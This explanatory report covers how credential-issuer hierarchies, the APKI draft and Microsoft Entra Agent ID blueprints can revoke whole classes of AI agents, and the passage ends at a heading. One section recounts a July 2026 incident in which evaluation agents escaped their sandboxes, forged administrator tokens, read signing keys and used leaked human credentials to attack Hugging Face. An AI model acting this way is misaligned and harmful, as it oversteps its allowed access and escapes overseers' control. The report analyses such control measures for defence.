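# Revoking every AI agent of one model, developer or platform through a hierarchy of credential issuers

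## How one revocation can disable many agents

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. When an agent books a flight or pays an invoice, the business it deals with may want to know whose agent it is. The agent can identify itself with a credential, which is a signed statement such as a certificate or an access token. The issuer signs the credential, and the relying party, which may be a website, bank or other agent, checks it before granting access.

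Issuers usually form a hierarchy. At the top is a root, whose key relying parties already trust. The root authorises intermediate issuers, each of which signs the credentials of one group of agents, such as those that run one version of a model, those that use one developer's models (the developer is the company that makes the model), or those on one platform (the software or service that hosts them). All the agents whose credentials depend on one intermediate issuer form a class. If relying parties stop accepting that issuer, every agent in the class loses access. When harmless agents lose access in this way, the loss is called collateral shutdown.

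One reason to revoke agents as a class is that they can share the same flaw. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation can start many instances from a single specification, so that one flaw appears identically in all of them and they fail together, faster than a human can intervene.

### One request through a three-level chain

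The mechanism comes from the web. *RFC 5280*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for certificates, defines the formats of certificates (the type known as X.509) and revocation lists, and an algorithm for validating a chain of certificates. Agent credentials may take other forms, but the same logic applies. An issuer signs each credential with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

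Suppose that a small company runs a bookkeeping agent on a hosting platform, and that the agent asks the company's bank to pay a supplier. The company is the operator, the party that deploys the agent for a purpose. The platform runs an intermediate issuer, which an industry-wide root has authorised. With its request the agent sends two documents. One is its own credential, which contains the agent's name and public key, the name of the intermediate issuer, a start and an end date, and the intermediate issuer's signature. The other is the intermediate issuer's certificate, which has the same kinds of entry plus a permission to sign credentials for others, and which carries the root's signature. The root's public key does not have to travel, because the bank already keeps it in a list of roots that it trusts. The bank's software then works down the chain, in roughly this order:

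1. It looks for the root in the bank's own list.
2. It verifies the signature on the intermediate issuer's certificate with the root's public key, and checks the dates and the permission to sign. Without that permission check, any agent with a credential could sign credentials for others.
3. It finds out whether the root has revoked the intermediate issuer.
4. It verifies the signature on the agent's credential with the intermediate issuer's public key, and checks the dates.
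5. It finds out whether the intermediate issuer has revoked this one credential.
6. It sends a random number for the agent to sign with its private key, which rules out a caller that has merely copied somebody else's credential.

Only after all this does the bank turn to a different matter, whether this agent may pay this supplier from this account.

The root then revokes the intermediate issuer, perhaps because other agents on the platform have begun to drain accounts. The next morning, the bookkeeping agent sends the same two documents. Its own credential is unchanged and nobody has revoked it. The signature still verifies, the end date is months away, and the agent still holds its private key. But the bank refuses at step 3, because its only reason to trust the agent's credential was the authority of the intermediate issuer, and the root has withdrawn that authority.

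In symbols, for an agent *a* under an intermediate issuer *I*:

accept(*a*) = T(root) ∧ V(*I*) ∧ S(*I*) ∧ V(*a*) ∧ S(*a*) ∧ P(*a*)

Here T means that the bank trusts the root, V means that the signature, dates and permissions are valid, S means that nobody has revoked the item, and P means that the agent has proved it holds its key. The sign ∧ means "and", so a single false term makes the whole expression false. S(*I*) is the same term for every agent in the class. To cut off 100,000 agents, issuers must identify each credential and publish 100,000 entries if they use S(*a*), but need only one entry if they use S(*I*). That entry also covers credentials that nobody has counted, including any that a thief has signed with the issuer's stolen key.

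Restoring the agents takes more work than disabling them. A single entry revokes an intermediate issuer, but the revocation is normally permanent, so the platform must set up a new issuer and give every harmless agent a new credential. That may mean issuing 100,000 credentials. Nothing in step 3 depends on how the bookkeeping agent has behaved.

### Ways for a credential to stop working

Revoking a credential means announcing, before it expires, that it is no longer valid. Four other events have a similar result for the agent seeking access to the bank, but they differ in who has to act.

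| Event | Who acts | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The issuer one level up | When each relying party learns of it | Set up a new issuer and issue new credentials |
| Distrust | Each relying party, for itself | When that party changes its own settings | Accept the issuer again |
| Suspension | The issuer one level up | When each relying party learns of it | Lift the hold; the old credentials work again |
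| Expiry | Nobody; the issuer fixed the date at the start | On the end date | Issue a new credential |
| Refusal to renew | The issuer | At the next expiry | Resume renewal |

Distrust needs no cooperation from any issuer. A bank can use it against a bad intermediate issuer that the root is slow or unwilling to revoke. It is also the remaining remedy against a bad root, because no issuer above the root can revoke it. However, a bank that distrusts an issuer protects only itself, not other relying parties. Suspension suits cases in which the facts are still unclear, because harmless agents lose access for some hours or days but do not need new credentials. Revocation lists for X.509 certificates support suspension with an entry marked as a hold, which the issuer can later remove.

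### How a relying party learns of a revocation

The oldest method is the revocation list. At regular intervals, an issuer publishes a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The bank downloads the file, verifies the signature and checks whether the certificates it has been shown are listed. Each list gives the date by which the next one will appear, and the bank may use its copy until then. This is one source of revocation delay, the time from the decision to revoke until the last relying party refuses the credential. A root's list of revoked intermediate issuers stays short because there are few of them, but a list of revoked agents could grow very long.

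With an online status check, the bank asks a server about a certificate when it receives a request, and the server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This answer is usually more current than a revocation list, but the bank then depends on the server for every request, and whoever runs the server can see which agents deal with which banks. The bank must also decide what to do when no answer comes. If it lets the request through, an attacker can escape revocation by blocking the query. If it refuses, a broken server shuts out every agent in the class, even though nobody has decided to revoke them.

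Short-lived credentials avoid most of this. The issuer signs a credential that lasts for minutes or hours, and the agent's software fetches a new one before the old one expires. To cut the agent off, the issuer stops renewing the credential. Companies already use such credentials for ordinary software. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) rate SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, as the most mature option for authenticating agents. Before signing a credential, a SPIFFE issuer examines the process requesting it. This is a form of attestation, which gives another party evidence it can check about what software or model is running. The evidence identifies the process but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. Reid and colleagues add that constant reissue is a poor fit for long-running agents.

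### Two conditions for any effect

Under all of these methods, a revoked agent keeps running with the same model and tools, and only the way others respond to it changes. For revocation to work, two conditions must therefore hold at the relying party.

First, the bank must require an agent credential. If the bookkeeping agent can log in through the customer website with its owner's password, the revocation does not affect it, because logging in that way skips step 3. The same is true if the agent uses an old access key that the company left in a configuration file. The bank would have to close every such route to agents, but it cannot close them to everyone because human customers use them too.

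The bank must also check the status of the issuer. Signatures do not fade, and a chain beneath a revoked intermediate issuer verifies perfectly until its dates run out. Software that looks up the status of the agent's credential and skips the issuer's will find nothing wrong and admit the entire class. (Both conditions assume that the agent sits in the right class to begin with, which a false label for its model would defeat.)

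### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Shutting down many agents at once became a practical matter in July 2026. On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, which were meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The counts come from data that OpenAI supplied, and METR notes that a small fraction of the activity is missing.

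Picking out 700 agents one by one would have been slow. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Stopping the whole experiment would have been quicker, but it would have halted tens of thousands of agents, well under a tenth of which took part in the attack. Any class revocation trades precision for speed in this way. Whether revocation could have worked here depends on what credentials the agents presented, and the answer differs between OpenAI's own systems and those outside the company.

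Internally, the agents shared a credential instead of each having their own. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 2026 that many research workloads shared, by design, a single credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Such a credential can show that a caller is a research workload, but not which agent is calling or which model it runs.

The checks on credentials also failed. On 26 June agents forged an administrator token, but its signature was invalid. They sent it to Artifactory together with a genuine refresh token, which the shared credential had let them get. Artifactory should have rejected the forgery, as the bank would at step 4, but it returned a properly signed administrator token.

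OpenAI then tried something close to a class revocation. On 5 July, after sustained agent activity had brought Artifactory down, responders took the compromised deployment offline and revoked agent credentials. Over that day and the next, they removed the shared credential from new workloads. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, having found a separate vulnerability in the rebuilt service. On 9 July, Artifactory issued access tokens valid for a year to callers that had not identified themselves. The first condition failed in practice because the agents could still get access in ways the revocation did not block.

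The issuer matters more than the credential because an agent that holds the issuer's signing key can replace any token that is revoked. Later, agents that ran code inside Artifactory read the key it used to sign administrator tokens and forged one with it. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found signing material left over from the earlier activity and forged another. OpenAI observed that these agents needed no permanent foothold, because they could generate new administrator credentials on demand. To stop this, the defender has to retire the signing key, which also invalidates everything the key has signed.

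Outside OpenAI, there was no agent credential to revoke. On 10 July an agent found 14 credentials of human Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could pick them up. A request made with one of these credentials looked to Hugging Face's systems like a request from its owner. The agents also used an application that was hosted on Modal, a cloud service, and required no authentication. Once inside Hugging Face, they collected the company's own production credentials. An independent commentary, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, judged that exposed service credentials enabled most of the attack once the agents could execute code, and recommended familiar remedies, including short-lived credentials.

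Hugging Face could not have identified a class of agents to shut out, either. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the agents, or even whether that model was hosted or freely downloadable. It used the remedy it had, which was to revoke and rotate the stolen credentials. The link to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already rotated two of them.

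Revoking the issuer for the agents' model on 11 July would probably not have stopped the attack, even if every OpenAI agent had carried a credential under an issuer for its model. The agents were using human users' tokens, and a site that admits humans by token will also admit an agent that holds one. The credentials would have helped with attribution only if the agents had presented them, and an agent that is already breaking rules has little reason to do so.

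OpenAI could stop the agents more directly because they ran on computers it controlled, but this still took time. It halted the active evaluations on 20 July and by 23 July had reports that every workload of the model family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version that had seen little use. OpenAI says it is now developing tools to halt evaluation workloads by workload type, agent type or task. It needed nine days to find every running copy of one model family in its own research environment, and finding copies on other people's machines would be harder. Revocation by relying parties is most useful for those copies.

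### Agent credentials in 2026

Few organisations could carry out such a revocation today. Otsuka and colleagues cite earlier figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that give a program access to a service), and the rest let them inherit the credentials of human staff. These second-hand figures deserve some caution, but the pattern matches what OpenAI found in its own research environment. Revoking a shared key cuts off whichever agents use it, and these may not be all the agents of one model, developer or platform. Revoking a staff member's credential also locks out that person.

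The technology is more advanced than current practice. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found none that covers the full life of an agent's identity. Authentication is the most mature part, and the weakest is delegation over several steps, in which one agent passes authority to a second, which passes it to a third. Commercial products exist for issuing and verifying agent identities, but they use incompatible credential formats and different roots. A bank that wanted to refuse one developer's agents would currently have to find that developer in several unconnected systems.

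Something like the bank example already operates in payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for holders of certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. A cardholder can authorise an agent to buy something, and the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched comparable schemes over the same period. In such schemes, a central party sets the rules and stays in contact with everyone who checks credentials, so the two conditions could be met.

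A significant part of the agent population on the open internet carries no verifiable identity. Reid and colleagues find that the underlying standards are mature, but that no widely trusted issuer exists to make agent credentials meaningful. The nearest precedent they see is Let's Encrypt, the free, automated issuer that helped make encrypted web connections near-universal, and no one has built an equivalent for agents. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but people who run an agent on their own machine have no comparable issuer, and a company has no incentive to vouch for agents it does not control. An agent without a verifiable identity can misbehave and then use another name at its next encounter.

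There is no reliable way to broadcast that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider that stays in contact with every party that might check it. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to build the infrastructure for this, but they report that none has taken on the task.

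## A proposed certificate hierarchy for agents

The bank example assumed a root, a set of intermediate issuers and a credential for every agent. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, proposes such a hierarchy in enough detail to test. Sharif argues that ordinary X.509 certificates suit agents badly because they last for days or years, while an agent may finish its work in milliseconds, and because they contain nothing about the model the agent runs. Sharif also considers revocation lists that issuers refresh hourly or daily too slow for agents that take thousands of actions a minute. Although there is no standard, 16% of enterprises in a March 2026 HID Global survey that Sharif cites already issued certificates to agents.

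APKI is a proposal by one person, Raza Sharif of the London company CyberSecAI. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months. The first version appeared on 10 April 2026. Version 01, the latest, is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. Its heading gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, which is Sharif's aim, not an IETF decision. In May the IETF's record of the April version showed no working group or other sponsor, and in July its history contained only Sharif's own upload. The August version still has the file name of a personal submission, which would change if a working group adopted the draft. The draft reports no deployment or measurements, so the times it gives are targets.

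### Root, organisation and agent

The root's signing key sits in tamper-resistant hardware with no network connection, and the root's certificate lasts 10 to 20 years. The root certifies only organisations' intermediate issuers. Every organisation that operates agents runs one or more of these issuers as automated online systems, with certificates that last one to five years. The intermediate issuers sign the agents' certificates, which last one hour by default, though an organisation can set any period from five minutes to 24 hours.

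To obtain a certificate, an agent generates a key pair and sends its organisation's issuer a request containing the name it wants and evidence about its model, software framework and organisation. The issuer checks the evidence, gives the agent a trust score from 0 to 100, and submits the certificate to a public log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the issuer adds to the certificate. Relying parties must refuse certificates without this timestamp, so an organisation that watches the logs can notice when somebody issues certificates in its name. The agent should renew its certificate halfway through the certificate's life, which by default means every 30 minutes.

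The trust score falls with time unless relying parties report good behaviour, and Sharif describes this decline as soft revocation. It has little effect within the life of one certificate. At the draft's typical rate of two points an hour, an agent that starts with a score of 80 still has 78 when its certificate expires. The organisation's own issuer calculates the score, which makes it a weak check on a malicious organisation. Relying parties may, however, subtract, say, ten points from every agent of an organisation they have doubts about, which is a useful, milder alternative to refusing them all.

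### Sixty seconds at the root, a day at the partner

Sharif treats expiry as the main way to end an agent's access. To revoke access sooner, issuers publish revocation lists, refreshed at least every 60 seconds, and run online status services that answer in under a second. If someone steals an intermediate issuer's key, the root must be able to revoke that issuer within 60 seconds.

It is hard to see how an offline root could do this, because somebody would have to reach the machine, sign a new list and carry it to a networked server within a minute. A root can avoid the problem by certifying a separate online service to sign status information on its behalf. But in APKI the root may certify only organisations' issuers, and the draft describes no such service.

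Even a root that met the target would have dealt with only the first part of the revocation delay, because partners still have to learn of the revocation. Organisations that accept one another's agents exchange trust bundles. A bundle is a small file in which an organisation lists the issuer certificates that others should trust for its agents, and the organisation publishes it on its own website. When an agent arrives from another organisation, the partner takes these steps:

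1. It retrieves the other organisation's bundle, or uses a cached copy.
2. It verifies the agent's certificate chain against the bundle.
3. It compares the agent's trust score with its own minimum.
4. It applies its own access policy.

The proposal has no separate step to check whether the root has revoked the issuer. Partners choose how long to cache a bundle, but they should refresh it at least daily. In IETF documents, "should" marks a recommendation, so a partner with good reason to refresh less often could still comply.

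Suppose that a thief has an issuer's key and goes on signing certificates. The root revokes the issuer after 60 seconds, and at the same moment the organisation removes it from the bundle. A partner that downloaded the old bundle just beforehand may use it for another day. The longest delay *D* is

*D* = *w* + *h*

where *w* is the time until the corrected bundle appears and *h* is the partner's refresh interval. With *w* at one minute and *h* at 24 hours, the result is 24 hours and one minute, and the root's 60 seconds hardly matter. If partners refresh at times spread evenly over the day, about 96% of them still accept the issuer an hour after the bundle changes, and half of them after 12 hours. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute could take 1.44 million in a day. This is the kind of delay for which Sharif criticises ordinary revocation lists.

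The one-hour certificates offer no protection in this case, since the thief can sign new ones. The public logs would reveal the new certificates, but a partner working from a cached bundle would still let in the agents that carry them.

The delay could also be much longer than a day. Each organisation publishes its own bundle, so an organisation that is the source of the problem can keep listing a revoked issuer. The root's decision may then have no effect, depending on what the bundle contains, and the draft is ambiguous on this. If the bundle lists the root, the partner's software can follow the chain down from the root and find the revocation. If it lists the organisation's issuer directly, the partner's software starts from that issuer, and standard certificate validation does not check whether the starting point has been revoked.

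| Situation | Longest time a partner could keep accepting the class |
|---|---|
| Partner checks the issuer on a list that the root refreshes every 60 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| Issuer stops signing; partner relies on a cached bundle | 1 hour by default, at most 24 hours |
| Issuer keeps signing; organisation corrects its bundle at once; partner refreshes daily | About 24 hours |
| Issuer keeps signing; bundle lists it directly and never changes | Until the partner drops the bundle or the issuer's certificate expires, up to 5 years |

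To close the gap, the partner has to ask the root about the issuer every minute or on every request. A live status check on the agent's certificate is not enough, because the issuer answers for its own agents, and whoever has stolen its key may be able to sign an answer of "good". The partner could still use bundles to record which organisations it deals with, as long as it did not treat a cached bundle as evidence that an issuer is still valid. A partner that learns of the problem another way can distrust the issuer immediately by deleting the bundle.

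### Delegation trees and issuer trees

APKI also has a tree of agents and sub-agents, which is easy to confuse with the tree of issuers. Suppose the bookkeeping agent starts one sub-agent to read invoices and another to prepare payments. Each sub-agent's certificate contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the bookkeeping agent's certificate. A sub-agent must not have wider permissions, a higher spending limit or a better trust score than its parent. Sharif recommends at most five such steps of delegation.

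If the issuer revokes the bookkeeping agent's certificate, it must also revoke the certificates of all the sub-agents below it, a process called cascade revocation. The issuer's online status service must show these revocations within one second, and its revocation list must show them within 60 seconds.

Cascade revocation covers an agent and all the sub-agents below it in the delegation chain, whereas revoking an issuer covers every agent whose certificate it signed. The company's issuer, not the bookkeeping agent, signs all three certificates, so the sub-agents' chains still verify after the bookkeeping agent's certificate is revoked. To stop the sub-agents, the issuer has to find them in an index and revoke each one. If every agent started three others, five steps of delegation would produce 363 sub-agents, and a cascade would need 364 revocation entries, including one for the top agent.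 Revoking the issuer takes a single entry, but it also cuts off the company's payroll agent and every other agent with a certificate from that issuer.

Neither operation depends on which model an agent runs. A cascade stops the invoice reader even if it runs a different model from its parent, but does not stop an agent in the next department that runs the same faulty model as the bookkeeping agent and took its instructions from somebody else.

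The draft also leaves two gaps in how cascades reach sub-agents. When the bookkeeping agent renews, it gets a new certificate with a new hash, but its sub-agents' certificates may still point to the old certificate. The issuer's index would have to link an agent's successive certificates for a cascade to reach those sub-agents, and the draft does not specify this. It also does not explain how a cascade reaches a sub-agent whose certificate comes from another organisation's issuer.

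### Classes that follow the operator

An APKI class consists of agents that one organisation operates. The issuer belongs to that organisation, and each agent's name contains a domain, the organisation, the agent's job and an identifier for the individual agent. An issuer can therefore represent an operator, or part of one if the operator runs several issuers.

This works well when the problem is confined to one company. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI both developed the models and operated the agents, so a class for OpenAI's agents would have had about the right scope, if those agents had presented credentials. It works less well for a flaw in a model version that thousands of companies use, because no issuer corresponds to that version.

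The model appears in APKI only in a provenance field, which gives its family and version along with the software framework and the organisation. The field must be "non-critical", so software that does not recognise it may ignore it. Software must reject a certificate that contains a critical extension it does not recognise. The issuer can also leave the field out, because a certificate should have all five of APKI's extensions but needs only one.

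The field's contents may also be false. Sharif calls self-declared provenance "trivially falsifiable" and wants relying parties that need high assurance to require at least verification by the issuer. But the issuer belongs to the operator. In the draft's sample certificate, CyberSecAI's own issuer verified a CyberSecAI agent that runs on a version of Claude. An operator with a reason to hide its model would be verifying its own claim. For regulated uses, the draft recommends an independent verifier.

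Suppose 2,000 organisations each run 50 agents, and ten at each organisation use a model version that turns out to be dangerous. Of the 100,000 agents, 20,000 need to stop.

- The root could revoke all 2,000 issuers. This would stop the dangerous agents and also 80,000 that use other versions.
- Each organisation could revoke its own ten agents, or refuse to renew them and wait up to an hour. This would be precise, but it requires 2,000 separate decisions. If one organisation in twenty did nothing, 1,000 of the agents would carry on.
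- Relying parties could refuse any certificate whose provenance field names the version. Each of them would have to add the rule for itself, and agents with a missing or false entry would get through.

The logs might help identify the affected organisations, but only if the published entries contain whole certificates. The draft defines a log entry as a hash of the certificate, which does not reveal the model. But its privacy section assumes that outsiders can see agents' capabilities and trust scores.

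### Revocation in other designs

Other published designs offer units of revocation that APKI lacks, mostly smaller ones. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) describes a broker that gives an agent a new access token for each task, valid for five minutes by default. The operator can revoke one token, all the tokens of an agent, all those for a task, or all those along a delegation chain. Revocations should spread in under 30 seconds, though the article presents no measurements for that figure. Artis lists no level for an issuer or a model, but if the broker stopped issuing and renewing tokens, every agent that depended on it would run out of valid ones within about five minutes.

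Sharif, who also wrote APKI, proposes a certificate with fields naming the agent's platform and owner in a second draft, *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (2026). The draft provides for a kill switch as well as revocation. An authorised person sends the serial number of an agent's certificate to an address given in the certificate, and the platform must halt that agent at once. Revocation alone leaves the agent running, but the kill switch depends on the platform's cooperation and works on one certificate at a time. Any certificate authority may be the issuer. In the specimen certificate, a Korean authority, CrossCert, is the issuer for an agent of Samsung Electronics. Revoking a shared issuer like that would shut out agents of otherwise unrelated companies. Another individual Internet-Draft, *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (2026), provides for revoking single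 sessions and announces these revocations by broadcast.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a global registry that signs an identity card for each agent. The card covers the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. The operator or the registry can revoke an agent's card, which also invalidates the cards of its sub-agents. This works because the parent agent's key signs each sub-agent's card, so the signatures follow the delegation tree and every chain that passes through an invalid card fails.

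In this design, "developer" means whoever built the agent's code, which may not be the company that made the model. A service can refuse all of a developer's agents by excluding the developer's identifier in its access policy. The model's name and version appear in the records of what an agent has used, but are not among the four items on the card.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to defining a class of agents that share a model. Each certificate contains a signed entry for the model's provider, name and version. It also contains a list of allowed models, all of which must appear on the list one level up. If an issuer near the top received a new certificate that left out a particular version, every certificate beneath it that still allowed that version would therefore fail this check.

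This has two weaknesses as a way to revoke a model. An agent could keep presenting the issuer's old certificate, with the longer list, unless somebody revoked that certificate and relying parties checked. Zhou's verification procedure would miss the revocation because it checks only whether the agent's own certificate has been revoked. The comparison is also too broad, because it would refuse an agent that runs a permitted model if the agent's own list still contained the withdrawn version.

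| Design | Units of revocation | Nearest thing to revocation by model |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif, APKI | Agent; agent with its sub-agents; organisation's issuer | Relying parties filter on an optional field |
| Sharif, certificate profile | Single certificate | An identifier for a model attribute |
| Artis | Token; agent; task; delegation chain | None listed |
| Zou and colleagues | Agent with its sub-agents | Services refuse one builder's agents |
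| Zhou | Single agent's certificate | Inherited list of allowed models |

None of these designs offers revocation by model as an operation that one party can carry out.

### Making a model version a class

To add such an operation to APKI, there would have to be issuers that sign only for agents running one particular version.

The smallest change would be for each organisation to run a separate issuer for every version it uses, since APKI already allows several issuers per organisation. The root would have to write the version into the issuer's certificate, much as Zhou does with the list of allowed models. With the 2,000 organisations, the root could then withdraw the dangerous version with 2,000 entries, without waiting for any organisation to act and without stopping agents that use other versions. However, the hierarchy would be larger. If each organisation used five versions, the root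 would have to certify 10,000 issuers.

Alternatively, the developer could run one issuer per version for all its customers' agents, and a single entry would be enough. This would require two changes to APKI's rules. The root would have to certify developers as well as operators, and an issuer could no longer be limited to names in its own domain. Customers would also depend on the developer's issuer at all hours. The 20,000 agents would need only about 11 signatures a second, but if the issuer broke down, the first agents would lose access after 30 minutes and the last after an hour.

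A third arrangement gives the agent two credentials, one from its organisation and one from an issuer for the model version. Relying parties demand both:

accept(*a*) = O(*a*) ∧ M(*a*)

Here O means that the organisation's chain is valid and nobody has revoked any part of it, and M means the same for the model's chain. Revoking the model issuer makes M false for every agent on that version. O stays true, so the operator can move the agent to another version and obtain a new model credential. The extra checking takes little time. Zhou measured 66 microseconds to verify a chain of two signatures on an Apple M2 computer, and about 33 more for each further signature. Most of the effort would go into running a second set of issuers and persuading relying parties to require both credentials.

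All three arrangements need further changes. Relying parties would have to reject certificates that lack the model information, which APKI now treats as optional. Issuers would need proof of which model an agent runs, from someone other than its operator. The provenance field holds one model family and one version, but it would need to hold several, because an agent may plan with one model and use a cheaper one for routine steps. It is not obvious whether such an agent should stop when only the cheaper model is withdrawn. Partners would also have to check the model issuer's status with the root, or agents on a withdrawn version could keep their access for a day through a cached bundle.

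## Microsoft's agent identity blueprints

APKI has no reported deployment, but Microsoft already runs a system in which one parent object controls many agents. Its Entra ID service manages the accounts and sign-ins of an organisation's staff and software, and Entra Agent ID extends that service to AI agents. Entra Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a set of engineering notes. Microsoft's agent-building products, Copilot Studio and Foundry, use its identities, and companies can also connect agents built with other firms' tools, such as Amazon Bedrock.

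### From blueprint to agent

Every organisation that uses Entra has a tenant, which is its own directory of users, software accounts and access rules. An administrator's powers normally apply only within their own tenant.

The parent object is the blueprint, which Microsoft describes as a template for creating agents of one type. It also holds the credentials that all those agents use to authenticate. It sits in the tenant of the organisation that published it. An organisation that uses the blueprint has a blueprint principal in its own tenant, a local object that represents the blueprint and lets it create agents there and obtain tokens for them. Each agent has an agent identity, an account with its own permissions that belongs to only one tenant. An agent that needs a mailbox or membership of a Teams channel can also have a user account.

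A company can keep a blueprint for its own use, or a vendor can publish one for its customers. A customer's administrator has to consent twice to a vendor's blueprint, as Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains. One consent creates the blueprint principal, and the other grants it permissions, which every agent the blueprint creates in the customer's tenant can inherit automatically.

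A class here is all the agents made from one blueprint, such as one department's invoice readers or a vendor's product at every customer. Microsoft's list of properties shared by a blueprint's agents includes the verified publisher (the organisation that built the agent) but not the model. A vendor could therefore change the model behind its product without changing the class, and agents from hundreds of unrelated blueprints could use the same faulty model.

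### Two exchanges for one token

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that only the blueprint can hold credentials. Compass Security tried to add them to a blueprint principal and to an agent identity, but could not. Microsoft's overview misleadingly describes each agent as having its own credentials. An agent's software has to use the blueprint's credential, in two exchanges. Suppose the bookkeeping agent needs to read invoices through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data.

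1. The software sends Entra the blueprint's credential, together with the identifier of the agent it wants to act as. Entra returns a token in the name of the blueprint principal. This token is useful only for a further exchange with Entra.
2. The software sends that token back in place of a password, this time under the agent's own identifier, and names Microsoft Graph as the service it wants to reach. Entra returns an access token in the agent's name.

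The software presents the access token to Microsoft Graph, which accepts it because Entra signed it. Graph never receives the blueprint's credential.

Entra will issue a token for an agent *a* only if several things are true at once. Slightly simplified:

issue(*a*) = K ∧ B ∧ L ∧ A ∧ C

K is true if the caller has a valid credential of the blueprint, B if the blueprint is enabled, L if its local blueprint principal is enabled, A if the agent identity is enabled, and C if no tenant policy blocks the request. B has the same value for all of the blueprint's agents worldwide, and L has the same value for all of its agents in one tenant. C can have the same value for every agent in the tenant, regardless of who made the agent.

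In the bank example, the bank had to find out that the root had revoked an issuer. With Entra, Microsoft both holds the switches and signs the tokens, so no relying party has to fetch a list or refresh a bundle. But Entra evaluates the formula only when somebody requests a token, so a token the agent already has can remain valid after the terms change.

### Four cuts

| Cut | Who can make it | Which agents get no new tokens | How to undo it |
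|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its owner or sponsor, or an administrator | That agent | An owner or administrator re-enables it |
| A blueprint in one tenant | An administrator of that tenant | The blueprint's agents in that tenant | Enable the blueprint principal again |
| A blueprint in all tenants | An administrator of the publisher's tenant | The blueprint's agents everywhere | Enable the blueprint again |
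| All agent identities in one tenant | An administrator of that tenant's access policies | Every agent that signs in under its own agent identity there | Switch the policy off |

All four are suspensions, since the objects stay in place and an administrator can restore them. All four also appear to leave existing tokens working until they expire. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* states that Entra immediately refuses new tokens to a deactivated ordinary application, while its existing tokens remain valid until expiry. The same rule probably applies to a blueprint, which is a kind of application registration, and Microsoft describes the other cuts as blocks on issuing tokens too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026) says the wait is usually no more than an hour. A sample agent token in Compass Security's tests lasted ten minutes.

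#### One agent

An administrator can disable a single agent in Entra's admin centre, and so can the agent's sponsor, a person the organisation makes answerable for it. According to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, disabling an agent blocks users' access to it and stops it from getting new tokens. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake cannot reverse this, and a resource owner or administrator has to recover the agent (*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, 2026, from the same website). This is sensible for a safety control, because a worried sponsor can act alone but someone with more authority decides when to restore the agent.

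Finding the right agent may take longer than disabling it. Microsoft acknowledges that audit logs record agents' actions under the same headings as those of ordinary software accounts, so investigators have to look up the identifiers to tell them apart.

#### A blueprint in one tenant

An organisation can stop all of a blueprint's agents in its own tenant by disabling the blueprint principal. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft's cloud services, calls this a kill switch. Like distrust, disabling the principal works even if the blueprint belongs to a vendor that is slow to respond or denies that anything is wrong.

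The customer can also delete the blueprint principal, which is much harder to reverse. According to Microsoft, a background task then deletes the agents beneath it, hours or days later. An administrator can restore what the task has deleted for 30 days, but has to restore each agent separately, because restoring the principal does not bring them back. The delay before deletion should not give the agents extra time, since they can't complete the first exchange without a blueprint principal. According to one Microsoft page, the task also deletes the agents' user accounts, but according to another, the accounts stay in the tenant, unable to sign in, until an administrator removes them by hand.

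#### A blueprint in all tenants

The publisher of a blueprint can stop its agents in every tenant. The current command is "Disable in all tenants", according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a list of documentation changes with AI-written summaries on the tracking website. Microsoft previously told administrators to select "Disable", and said this would affect only the chosen blueprint or agent. It did not mention that a blueprint might have agents in other organisations' tenants, so an administrator could have shut down customers' agents while meaning to disable only those in their own tenant.

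Ordinary applications have had a similar switch since February 2026. *RM545894*, an entry in Microsoft's product roadmap, describes it as a way to freeze a suspicious application across tenants without losing its configuration.

Microsoft can also disable an ordinary application in all tenants. Blueprints share a technical basis with ordinary applications, which suggests that Microsoft can disable them in the same way. If so, Microsoft would be like the root in the bank example and could stop a vendor's agents when the vendor would not. It would have to disable each blueprint separately, because none of the documented switches covers everything one publisher has made.

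#### Every agent identity in a tenant

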